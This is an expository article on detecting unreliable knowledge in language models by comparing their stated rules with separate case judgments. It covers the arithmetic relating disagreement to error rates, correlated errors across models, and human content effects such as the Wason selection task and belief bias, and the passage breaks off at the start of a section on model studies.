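# Using disagreements between a model's stated rules and its case judgments to find unreliable knowledge

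## Stated rules, case judgments and how they are compared

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. It can state a general rule and judge a particular example, but the two may conflict. A model may define a sonnet correctly and then accept a poem that the definition excludes, or it may classify poems well but give a definition that excludes many of the sonnets it identified. These conflicts help people find unreliable parts of a model's knowledge, because when two answers can't both be true, a person can tell that at least one is false without knowing which.

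A *stated rule* is the principle, definition or law that a model gives when the question contains no example. A *case judgment* is the model's verdict on one example when the question contains no rule. The *rule-implied verdict* is the verdict that follows from applying the stated rule to that example. A *disagreement* occurs when the rule-implied verdict conflicts with the case judgment.

A single pair of conflicting answers is evidence only that disagreements exist. The claim that disagreements predict errors, meaning that a model is wrong more often on topics where its answers conflict, needs its own evidence. So does the claim that a disagreement shows which answer is wrong.

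### One number and two questions

Suppose someone asks a model how to tell whether a whole number is divisible by 9, and the model replies that it is divisible exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9. This is correct, and the textbook *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) gives the same test with the words "if and only if". The test works because 10, 100 and 1,000 each leave a remainder of 1 on division by 9. For 5,274 this gives

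$$5{,}274 = (5 \times 999 + 2 \times 99 + 7 \times 9) + (5 + 2 + 7 + 4) = 5{,}256 + 18.$$

Any whole number equals a multiple of 9 plus the sum of its digits, so it is divisible by 9 exactly when its digit sum is. The digits of 5,274 add up to 18, and 5,274 is indeed 9 × 586. But when the same person opens a new conversation and asks only whether 5,274 is divisible by 9, the model answers no.

The example is invented, and a current model would rarely get it wrong, but a reader can check every step. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports a similar, real conflict in two older models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals in general, both gave the correct procedure (line up the decimal points, then compare digit by digit from the left). Claude Sonnet 4 even used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and compared them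 correctly.

### From two answers to a comparison

The procedure is to ask the model to state a rule, choose a case the rule covers, get the model's judgment of that case in a separate context, work out the verdict the rule implies, and compare that verdict with the model's judgment. An error at any step can produce a false disagreement or hide a true one.

The comparison only works for topics that have a rule. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use "concepts" to mean compact, reusable pieces of knowledge that constrain what counts as a valid instance across many contexts. The year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is not a concept in this sense, since no further cases fall under it. The stated rule must also be complete. When Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, graded models' definitions of a Shakespearean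 sonnet, they required both the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and iambic pentameter. A definition that gives only the rhyme scheme would wrongly include poems in other metres. Finally, the rule must be specific, because a vague one such as "it depends on the number" cannot conflict with any case judgment.

The next step is to choose a case that the rule settles. An "if and only if" rule, such as the digit-sum test for 9, settles every whole number. For example, the digits of 10,835 add up to 17, so it is not divisible by 9. A one-way rule settles only some numbers. "If a number ends in 0, it is divisible by 5" is true but doesn't apply to 35, so a model that states it and then calls 35 divisible by 5 has not contradicted itself. The choice of case also determines whether a mistaken rule shows up. Suppose the model confuses the test for 9 with the test for 3 and requires only that the digit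 sum be a multiple of 3. This rule gives the right verdict on 5,274, whose digits add up to 18, but the wrong one on 5,271, whose digits add up to 15.

The case question belongs in a separate context because a language model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so they can influence its next answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 10,733 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorisation 3 × 3,577 as support, which actually equals 10,731. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. Across three sets of such questions, it rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately.

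Asking more recent models related questions in a shared context can hide many of their inconsistencies. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. When a model judged the single rules and the whole set in one response, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent. When the researchers asked about each rule in a separate call, the verdict on the whole set conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 40 to 80% of scenarios. The study compared verdicts with each other, not stated rules with case judgments, but a model that sees a rule question and a case question together can probably make those answers match too.

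Separation can also remove context that the model needs. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with answers to the same message in isolation, and 44.7% differed materially. The answers given with the full conversation were also better on average, presumably because the earlier turns held information that the last message needed. So the case question has to contain everything the verdict depends on, or a conflict may only reflect missing information.

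To derive the rule-implied verdict, a program, a person or a model has to apply the stated rule to the case. For divisibility, a one-line program can add the digits and test the sum. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias, also uses programs to apply rules stated in plain English. The model under test states a hypothesis about triples of integers, and a language model translates it into a Python function that returns true or false for a given triple. The translation is the weak point, because a function that misstates the rule will create false disagreements between the rule and the model's judgments. If a rule depends on words such as "reasonable" or "ironic", a program can't apply it, so a person or a further model call has to.

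Having the model under test do the derivation adds another source of error. A model that adds the digits of 5,274 and gets 17 will answer "not divisible" even if its rule is correct. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) separates faulty derivations from faulty inputs in poker-playing agents, which wrote down their estimated chances of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule for comparing them, and a decision. For an agent running on Anthropic's Haiku model, 33.4% of the errors were cases where the rule was correct and the inputs were plausible, but the decision did not follow from them. Another 37.8% began with a badly wrong estimate of the chances, and the rest were close calls.

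What remains is counting. If $r_i$ is the rule-implied verdict on pair $i$ and $c_i$ the case judgment, the disagreement rate over $n$ pairs is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \neq c_i\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise.

### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no question has four possibilities, and the number 5,274 can illustrate them all. The wrong rule in the table, that the digits must add up to exactly 9, is a natural mistake because it works for every multiple of 9 from 9 to 90.

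| Outcome | Stated rule: divisible by 9 when the digits add up to | Rule-implied verdict | Case judgment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | a multiple of 9 | divisible | divisible | agreement |
| Only the rule right | a multiple of 9 | divisible | not divisible | disagreement |
| Only the case right | exactly 9 | not divisible | divisible | disagreement |
| Both wrong | exactly 9 | not divisible | not divisible | agreement |

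A model's stated rule and its case judgments can therefore agree when both are right or when both are wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues give a human example: someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that match this rule and are all wrong in the same way. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) even argues that shared errors are a better sign of coherent knowledge than shared correct answers. A model that gives the same right answer in two languages may have learned it separately from texts in each, but the same wrong answer in both is less likely to have been learned separately and suggests one underlying misunderstanding.

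When a question has more than two possible answers, the stated rule and the case judgment can both be wrong even when they disagree. If the question is what remainder 5,274 leaves on division by 9, the stated rule might imply 3 and the case judgment might be 5, when the correct answer is 0. A conflict shows only that at least one answer is wrong.

### Which rules a case can contradict

Even that much holds only for some rules. Definitions have the form "for every $x$, if $x$ meets condition $C$, then $V$ holds of $x$", and so do strict laws, such as the conservation of energy or a theorem of arithmetic. Anyone who accepts such a rule and accepts that a particular thing meets $C$, but denies $V$ of it, contradicts themselves.

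A default rule tolerates exceptions, so a single contrary case does not refute it. But the same grammatical form can express either a default rule or a strict one. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, "dogs are mammals" seems to require that all dogs be mammals, whereas "ravens are black" is compatible with a few white albino ravens. A prompt can at least raise the question of strictness by asking for a rule "without exceptions" or for the exact conditions.

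Norms raise a different difficulty. In *On Norms In General*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright contrasts laws of nature, which describe and are true or false, with laws of the state, which prescribe conduct and have no truth-value. If the course of nature departs from a law, the law needs correcting, but when people break a law of the state, the authorities first try to correct the people. A model that states a norm and then acts against it may therefore have misbehaved, but it has not contradicted itself. It does that only if it also judges that the conduct complied, and only if the norm is exact enough to settle the matter, as a speed limit is, which most norms are not. In one of Liao and colleagues' scenarios, an AI assistant tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach of the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule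 alone, but no breach when it saw the whole set. That could be a lapse, but lawyers also sometimes read one provision in the light of its neighbours, and the specification has no official answers to check against.

### Asking again and asking differently

Two older checks also look for conflict among a model's answers, and researchers call all of them tests of "consistency". The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of the word.

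The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the answers can differ. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o five times how many full stops are in the string ".!..!..!" and got 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The string contains five. The variation was a sign that the answers were unreliable, but a majority vote would still have given the wrong count.

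Resampling cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors and identified them by drawing 15 further samples for each wrong answer. They then tested a detector that measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A model that denied on all 15 attempts that 5,274 is divisible by 9 would appear reliable. The model's stated digit-sum rule could still expose the error, because the rule comes from a different question. Tan and colleagues did not measure how often stated rules expose such errors in practice.

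Paraphrasing a question changes its wording but keeps its content, as when "Is 5,274 a multiple of 9?" becomes "Does 9 go into 5,274 without remainder?" In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) class this as a test of invariance, in which changing the input should not change the answer. They distinguish it from checks that use different questions whose answers must be logically related. Comparing a stated rule with a case judgment is a check of the second kind (software engineers use the same idea and call it metamorphic testing). It can catch an error that persists however the case question is reworded, but it requires the extra step of deriving what the rule implies for the case, which can introduce mistakes.

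### Checking without an answer key

None of this is necessary for 5,274, since anyone with a calculator can mark the answer. Marking harder questions quickly becomes expensive. To test 32 concepts in the ordinary way, Mancoridis and colleagues had economics PhD students write examples for game theory and hired behavioural scientists to label Reddit posts for psychological biases. When specialists have not settled a question, there may be nobody who can mark the answer.

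Comparing two answers means asking whether both can be true, which is a narrower question than whether either one is true. A reader with no medical training can see that "never combine these two drugs" conflicts with approving a prescription that contains both. Pres and colleagues argue that specifying how answers should be related is often easier than specifying the right answers. The work is also easy to automate. Mancoridis and Hitzig collected 3,951 comparisons from ten models without grading the generated material for correctness. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, and a second call to the same model then has to answer it. The poker study could likewise compare an agent's decision with the agent's own restated rule without assuming that the study's reference strategy was correct.

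Pres and colleagues also propose a use in science, but report no results for it. A model trained on the past positions of planets may predict their next positions very well even though nobody can extract a law of motion from it. One could ask the model to state the law, apply that law to the same past positions, and check whether it reproduces the model's own predictions.

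## What a rate of disagreement says about a rate of error

Suppose a model's stated rules conflict with its case judgments on 27.5% of pairs, and nobody has checked whether any of the answers are correct. That figure sets a minimum for the model's errors but no useful maximum, and it does not show whether most of the errors are in the rules or the case judgments. The arithmetic is simplest when a question has only two possible verdicts, such as "divisible" and "not divisible".

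### The minimum

Let $r$ be the chance that the rule-implied verdict is wrong on a randomly chosen pair, $c$ the chance that the case judgment is wrong, and $b$ the chance that both are wrong. With only two verdicts available, two wrong answers must be the same answer, so a disagreement occurs exactly when one answer is wrong and the other is right. The rule-implied verdict alone is wrong with chance $r - b$, and the case judgment alone with chance $c - b$. The chance of a disagreement is therefore

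$$m = (r - b) + (c - b) = r + c - 2b.$$

The disagreement rate $D$ in a sample of pairs estimates $m$. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same equation, written in terms of agreement, for any two yes-or-no classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

Since $b$ cannot be negative, $r + c$ is at least $m$, and the larger of the two is at least $m/2$. If $m$ is 27.5%, then at least one kind of answer is wrong on 13.75% of pairs or more. Mancoridis and colleagues claim a similar lower bound for what they call potemkins, which are wrong answers about a concept from a model that has passed questions that would show understanding in a person. But $b$ could be as large as the whole agreement rate, $1 - m$, which would make $r + c$ equal to $2 - m$. So the average of the two error rates could be anywhere from 13.75% to 86.25%.

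However, the two rates can't differ by more than $m$, because $r - c$ is the difference between two non-negative quantities that add up to $m$. If an earlier audit had put $r$ at 5% and the disagreement rate were 27.5%, $c$ would be between 22.5% and 32.5%.

A wrong rule often gives the right verdict, so $r$ is not the share of stated rules that are wrong. The mistaken rule for divisibility by 9 described earlier, that the digits must add up to exactly 9, gives the wrong verdict on only 835 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers, or about 9%. If half of the four-digit numbers tested are multiples of 9, it gives the wrong verdict on about 42% of them. So both $r$ and $m$ depend on the choice of cases as well as on the rule.

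### A worked example with 400 pairs

Take $r = 0.05$ and $c = 0.25$, and suppose the errors are independent, meaning that a wrong rule-implied verdict makes a wrong case judgment neither more nor less likely. Then $b = rc = 0.0125$ and $m = 0.275$. The chance that the case judgment is wrong, given what the comparison found, is

$$P(\text{case wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{c-b}{m}, \qquad P(\text{case wrong} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{b}{1-m}.$$

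The table gives the expected counts in 400 pairs. The middle column keeps both error rates but raises $b$ to 0.04, so most of the rule's errors fall on pairs where the case judgment is also wrong. The last column swaps the error rates.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Independent, rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ and $c$ | 5% and 25% | 5% and 25% | 25% and 5% |
| Both right | 285 | 296 | 285 |
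| Only the rule-implied verdict wrong | 15 | 4 | 95 |
| Only the case judgment wrong | 95 | 84 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Disagreement rate | 27.5% | 22% | 27.5% |
| Case wrong, given disagreement | 86% | 95% | 14% |
| Case wrong, given agreement | 1.7% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

When the errors are independent, the check works well, because re-examining only the 110 disagreements would find 95 of the 100 wrong case judgments. When the errors overlap, the model is just as accurate but looks more reliable, because its answers conflict less often. The case judgment is also three times as likely to be wrong when it agrees with the stated rule.

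The overlap in the middle column is not extreme. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of a joint error as

$$b = rc + \rho\sqrt{r(1-r)\,c(1-c)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of error. A $b$ of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. Among AI models that judge which of two responses is better, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three come from different companies and were right 91 to 93% of the time, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Those are answers to one question from several models, and a stated rule and a case judgment answer different questions, so their errors may overlap less.

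### Errors that leave no conflict

Unmarked verdicts cannot determine $b$, however many we collect. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for two models judging the same claims, and the argument applies directly here. When the two answers in a pair agree, they could both be right or both be wrong, and the recorded verdicts would be the same either way. A model that stated "every whole number is divisible by 9" and answered yes to every case would never disagree with itself, but it would be wrong on eight numbers out of nine.

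In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake make the same point about classifiers trained on different data, noting that a learner that always gives the same output has a disagreement rate of zero whatever its error rate. They also used disagreement to estimate error on eight classification tasks, such as separating baseball documents from hockey documents. With randomly chosen training data, their estimate was too low on every data set, even though they used the training error whenever it was higher.

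Disagreement sometimes tracks error much more closely. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) describes training a neural network twice on the same data from different random starting points. The two networks' disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice their error rate, but it was remarkably close to the error rate. By the formula for $m$, two networks with error rate $e$ that also disagree at rate $e$ must share half of their errors. Stated rules and case judgments may not share half of theirs, so this result does not justify reading $D$ as an error rate.

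Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some shared errors by asking models about opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both statements, both have made a mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. In tests on 15 open-weight models, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this caught between 30 and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set. The method fails for rule and case pairs when a program derives the verdict from the stated rule. However wrong the rule is, the program always returns opposite verdicts for "divisible by 9" and "not divisible by 9", so it never accepts both. To estimate $b$, somebody has to check a sample of the agreements for errors. In the middle column of the table, a sample of 100 agreements would contain about five wrong case judgments.

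### Which answer is the better bet

When the two answers disagree, exactly one is wrong, and the odds that it is the case judgment are $(c - b)$ to $(r - b)$. Shared errors subtract the same amount from both sides, so if $c$ is larger than $r$, the rule-implied verdict is more likely to be right at every possible value of $b$, and vice versa. Someone choosing between the answers therefore only needs to know which kind is wrong more often. The overlap affects only how likely the preferred answer is to be right, which rises from 86% to 95% in the table.

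The disagreement rate $m$ can't show whether the rule or the case judgment is more likely to be right, because swapping their error rates, $r$ and $c$, leaves $m$ unchanged. The error rates also have to come from items like the one in dispute. A model might judge large numbers badly but have memorized the two-digit multiples of 9. On a test of mostly large numbers, its case judgments would look less accurate than its rule, but they could still be more reliable for the number 72.

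### Adding a third answer

One disagreement rate gives one equation in three unknowns, $r$, $c$ and $b$. Assuming that the errors are independent removes $b$ but leaves two unknowns. Recording which answer was yes and which was no isn't enough either. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* works through the equivalent problem for two diagnostic tests that err independently. The test results give three independent equations in five unknowns: how common the infection is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test correctly clears a healthy person.

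A third answer to the same question solves the problem, if all the errors are independent and no answer is wrong more than half the time. Two answers with error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{ij} = (1-e_i)(1-e_j) + e_i e_j.$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factorises:

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

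Let $u_i = 1 - 2e_i$. Three answers make three pairs, so we know the products $u_1u_2$, $u_1u_3$ and $u_2u_3$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $u_1^2$.

Suppose answer 1 is the rule-implied verdict, answer 2 the case judgment, and answer 3 comes from some independent source. Answers 1 and 2 agree on 77% of items, 1 and 3 on 86%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The three products are then 0.54, 0.72 and 0.48, so

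$$u_1^2 = \frac{0.54 \times 0.72}{0.48} = 0.81, \qquad u_1 = 0.9, \qquad e_1 = \frac{1-0.9}{2} = 0.05.$$

Dividing the first two products by 0.9 gives $u_2 = 0.6$ and $u_3 = 0.8$, so the case judgment is wrong on 20% of items and the third answer on 10%. We can calculate these rates without marking any items. The requirement that no answer be worse than chance rules out the negative root, which would give error rates of 95%, 80% and 90% from the same data.

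Researchers estimated error without an answer key long before language models existed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) did this for patient records, where the true response may not be available. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios and colleagues, gives the exact solution for three classifiers. A later paper with the same title (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints between categories, since predictions that break a constraint must include at least one error.

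### Why three answers from one model are not enough

The obvious way to get a third answer is to ask the model the case question again. This goes badly wrong. Suppose the rule-implied verdict is wrong on 5% of items and the case judgment on 20%, and the model gives the same case judgment both times. The rule agrees with each case judgment on 77% of items, and the two case judgments agree on 100%. The formula gives

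$$u_1^2 = \frac{0.54 \times 0.54}{1} = 0.2916, \qquad u_1 = 0.54,$$

which means an estimated error rate of 23% for the rule and zero for the case judgment. The more accurate answer takes all the blame, because the method treats the repeated answer as a second witness. Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, are exactly the ones that produce this.

Asking a real model the same question again is nearly as bad. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions whose answers can only be estimated. Repeated answers to any one question scattered independently around the model's average answer, but that average was itself wrong by an amount that varied between questions. As a result, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906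 across questions. The three-answer formula needs these errors to be independent across questions, and random variation between samples does not make them so. These were numerical estimates, but if the errors of two yes-or-no case judgments had a correlation of 0.9, the formula would still give an error rate of 22% for the rule and 2% for the case judgment.

Rewording the case question or asking for a second rule may weaken the correlation, but every answer still comes from the same training. Using different models helps less than expected. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine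 agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Classifiers can make dependent errors even when they are designed not to. Platanios and colleagues tested their method on a system that learns from web text whether a phrase names, say, a river or a vegetable. Its designers had given each classifier different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that occur with a phrase, to try to make their errors independent. The rates at which classifiers erred together still differed from the rates expected under independence by about eight times the expected rates, on average. The three-answer solution was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates were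 impossible. A method that used four classifiers and found the least dependent errors that fit the data was off by 0.5 points.

Medical researchers defend the assumption of independent errors by choosing tests that work differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid in Nairobi, argues that its three tests err independently because they have different targets. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be a third verdict from a calculation, a measurement or a person. With exactly three answers, solving the equations uses all the agreement rates, so none are left to check independence. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that this check becomes possible with more than three, and that the method overestimates the tests' accuracy when errors generally coincide.

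### Other ways the arithmetic can fail

With more than two possible verdicts, two wrong answers can conflict. If this happens with chance $d$, the disagreement rate becomes $r + c - 2b + d$. The sum $r + c$ is still at least $m$, because $d$ cannot exceed $b$. In a conflict, the kind of answer with the lower error rate is still more likely to be right, but its chance of being right may be low, since both answers can be wrong. But some joint errors can now be detected, because they produce conflicts.

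If the rule tolerates exceptions, as "birds fly" does, some conflicts involve no error, and $m$ can be larger than $r + c$.

The error rate of the rule-implied verdict, $r$, includes any mistakes in deriving that verdict from the rule. Suppose a model does the derivation and, on a random 10% of pairs, reaches the opposite of the verdict the rule implies. A rule that would have been wrong on 5% of pairs now yields wrong verdicts on 14%. With independent errors and $c$ still at 25%, the disagreement rate rises from 27.5% to 32%, and the share of disagreements in which the case judgment is wrong falls from 86% to 67%, even though the model's rules and case judgments haven't changed.

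## How the content of a problem changes reasoning in people and models

The error rate of a model's case judgments depends partly on what the test cases are about. A problem is usually easier when its correct answer is also the believable one. Psychologists found this in people long before anyone tested a language model for it, by changing a problem's subject matter while keeping its logical form fixed. A *content effect* is a change in accuracy caused by the subject matter alone.

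### Four cards and a rule

In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason described a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards.

The correct choice is D and 7. Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 can break the rule, so the D needs checking, as does the 7, which might have a D on its back. The 3 doesn't need checking, because the rule allows cards without a D to have a 3. In the first four studies of the task, only 4% of participants chose D and 7. Most chose D and 3, or D alone.

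In another version of the task, each card represents a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly choose to check the beer and 16 cards, which correspond to D and 7.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and separated three kinds of rule: abstract rules, such as the one about letters and numbers; everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport; and deontic rules, which state what somebody must or may do. The table gives the percentage of people who made each choice, with the original cards standing for their counterparts in the other experiments.

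| Kind of rule | Experiments | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Deontic | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

These percentages leave out everyone who made any other choice, because many of the original papers report only these four. The share of all participants who solved the task was therefore lower, but the difference between abstract and deontic rules is too large for the omission to explain.

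### Why the bar is easier

Familiarity is the simplest explanation, but it fits the evidence only partly. People know what under-age drinking looks like, so they can remember a violation instead of working one out. If familiarity explained everything, any familiar subject would help and an unfamiliar rule would not. In the pooled figures, however, everyday rules raised the share of correct answers only from 19 to 29%. Ragni and colleagues also point out that a rule about the postage on letters helped only people who were familiar with it, while some other deontic rules helped even without familiarity.

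Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general pattern, or schema, for permissions. It includes the principles that a person must meet a condition before taking some action, and that anyone who has not met the condition must not take the action. The second principle leads people directly to the 16-year-old. Their theory predicts that people will find a rule easy to reason about whenever they read it as a permission, even if they have never seen it before.

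In 1989 Leda Cosmides proposed a narrower theory, in which evolution gave people a special ability to detect cheats. It applies to social contracts, which are rules of the form "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost". The theory predicts an improvement only when somebody could take a benefit without paying. It also predicts that people will look for cheats even when logic requires a different check. Suppose the rule is "if you pay the cost, you take the benefit". Logic requires checking the cards of people who paid and people who did not take the benefit. Someone looking for cheats would instead check the cards of people who took the benefit and people who did not pay.

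*A cheater-detection module?* disputes this reading of the card task and stresses that the two versions use different kinds of rules. The rule about letters and numbers is descriptive, so it might be false, and people are asked to test it. In the drinking version, people look for customers who break a deontic rule, which is in force whatever the customers do. The versions therefore differ in task as well as subject matter, and the jump from 19 to 64% is not purely a content effect.

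People can also choose the correct cards without using logic. Jonathan Evans reported in 1972 that about 60% of people answer correctly when the rule has the form "if there is a D, then there is *not* a 3". The correct cards to turn over are D and 3, the two the rule mentions. People who simply pick the mentioned cards get this version right and the original wrong.

Psychologists have not agreed on how to explain performance on the selection task. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* describes 16 theories of the task, based on ideas ranging from formal logic to probability. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, reproduces the abstract of a later version of the meta-analysis, which eliminates most of the theories. It also reports that people who made repeated choices with feedback switched from looking for confirming cases to looking for counterexamples, so the usual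 failure is not a fixed limit on people's ability.

### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have also asked people to judge complete arguments, usually *syllogisms*, which draw a conclusion from two premises about how categories overlap. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises or the conclusion are actually true. *Belief bias* is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

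Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used premises such as "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive". These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones cannot be addictive. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Most people, however, think the first conclusion is false and the second is true.

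In the first experiment, 24 students each read four short passages containing premises like these and said whether a conclusion followed. Two further experiments tested 64 and 32 students. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument. Perfect reasoners would accept every argument in the first two columns and none in the last two.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
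|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when belief and logic pointed to the same answer and 27% of the time when they conflicted. The second experiment ruled out some mundane explanations, because belief affected the answers whether students saw the premises in a passage or alone, and whether or not they had to explain their answers. In the third, the instructions twice told students to answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but two-thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

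Students still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall, and validity made a larger difference when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a believable conclusion without much thought and check an unbelievable one more carefully. This fits the first row of the table very well, since validity made no difference to believable conclusions there, but it fits the other two rows less well, since validity did make a difference in those. They also suggested that people misunderstand what "follows" requires, and may rely on belief when they find that a conclusion is possible but not certain. This explains why people accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but not why so many reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

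### Two kinds of reasoning, or a lower threshold

Many psychologists explain belief bias with two kinds of reasoning, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. In the simplest version, people first answer from belief and use logic to correct that answer only if they take the time, so the logical answer should arrive late. *When fast logic meets slow belief* argues against that order, citing evidence that information about validity is available early. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting problems to support a model in which both kinds of reasoning run in parallel and people need extra time to resolve conflicts between them.

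*When fast logic meets slow belief* also suggests that belief bias may be an average over people who use different strategies. The explanations recorded in the second 1983 experiment are consistent with this. Of the 29 students who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected such an argument. Students may have made up some of these explanations afterwards, so they are not direct evidence of how anyone reached an answer.

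A further possibility is that belief leaves the ability to reason unchanged and makes people more willing to say "valid". In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, every argument seems more or less strong to the person judging it, and the person accepts it if its strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the strengths of invalid arguments have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of valid arguments have the same spread around a higher mean $\mu$, then

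$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{valid}) = \Phi(\mu - \tau), \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{invalid}) = \Phi(-\tau),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The value of $\mu$ measures how well someone can tell valid from invalid arguments, and $\tau$ measures how reluctant they are to accept any.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give an example of two people who can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well ($\mu = 1$ for both) but have different thresholds for accepting an argument. The person with a threshold of 0 accepts 84% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, a gap of 34 percentage points. The person with a threshold of 1.5 accepts 31% and 7%, a gap of 24 points, and so seems less sensitive to logic. A change in the gap between acceptance rates therefore need not mean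 a change in reasoning ability.

In the first 1983 experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises, which does not look like a pure change in the threshold for accepting conclusions. But that experiment was small. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, believability did not affect people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments. It mainly changed their willingness to accept them. People differed around this average, and earlier work by Trippas had found that believability did affect accuracy among those of higher cognitive ability.

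### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* whether models have the same difficulties. They wrote new problems because models may have seen the classic ones in training. For a version published in 2024, they recruited 985 people in two rounds to answer the same problems and compared them with five models. The models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now outdated.

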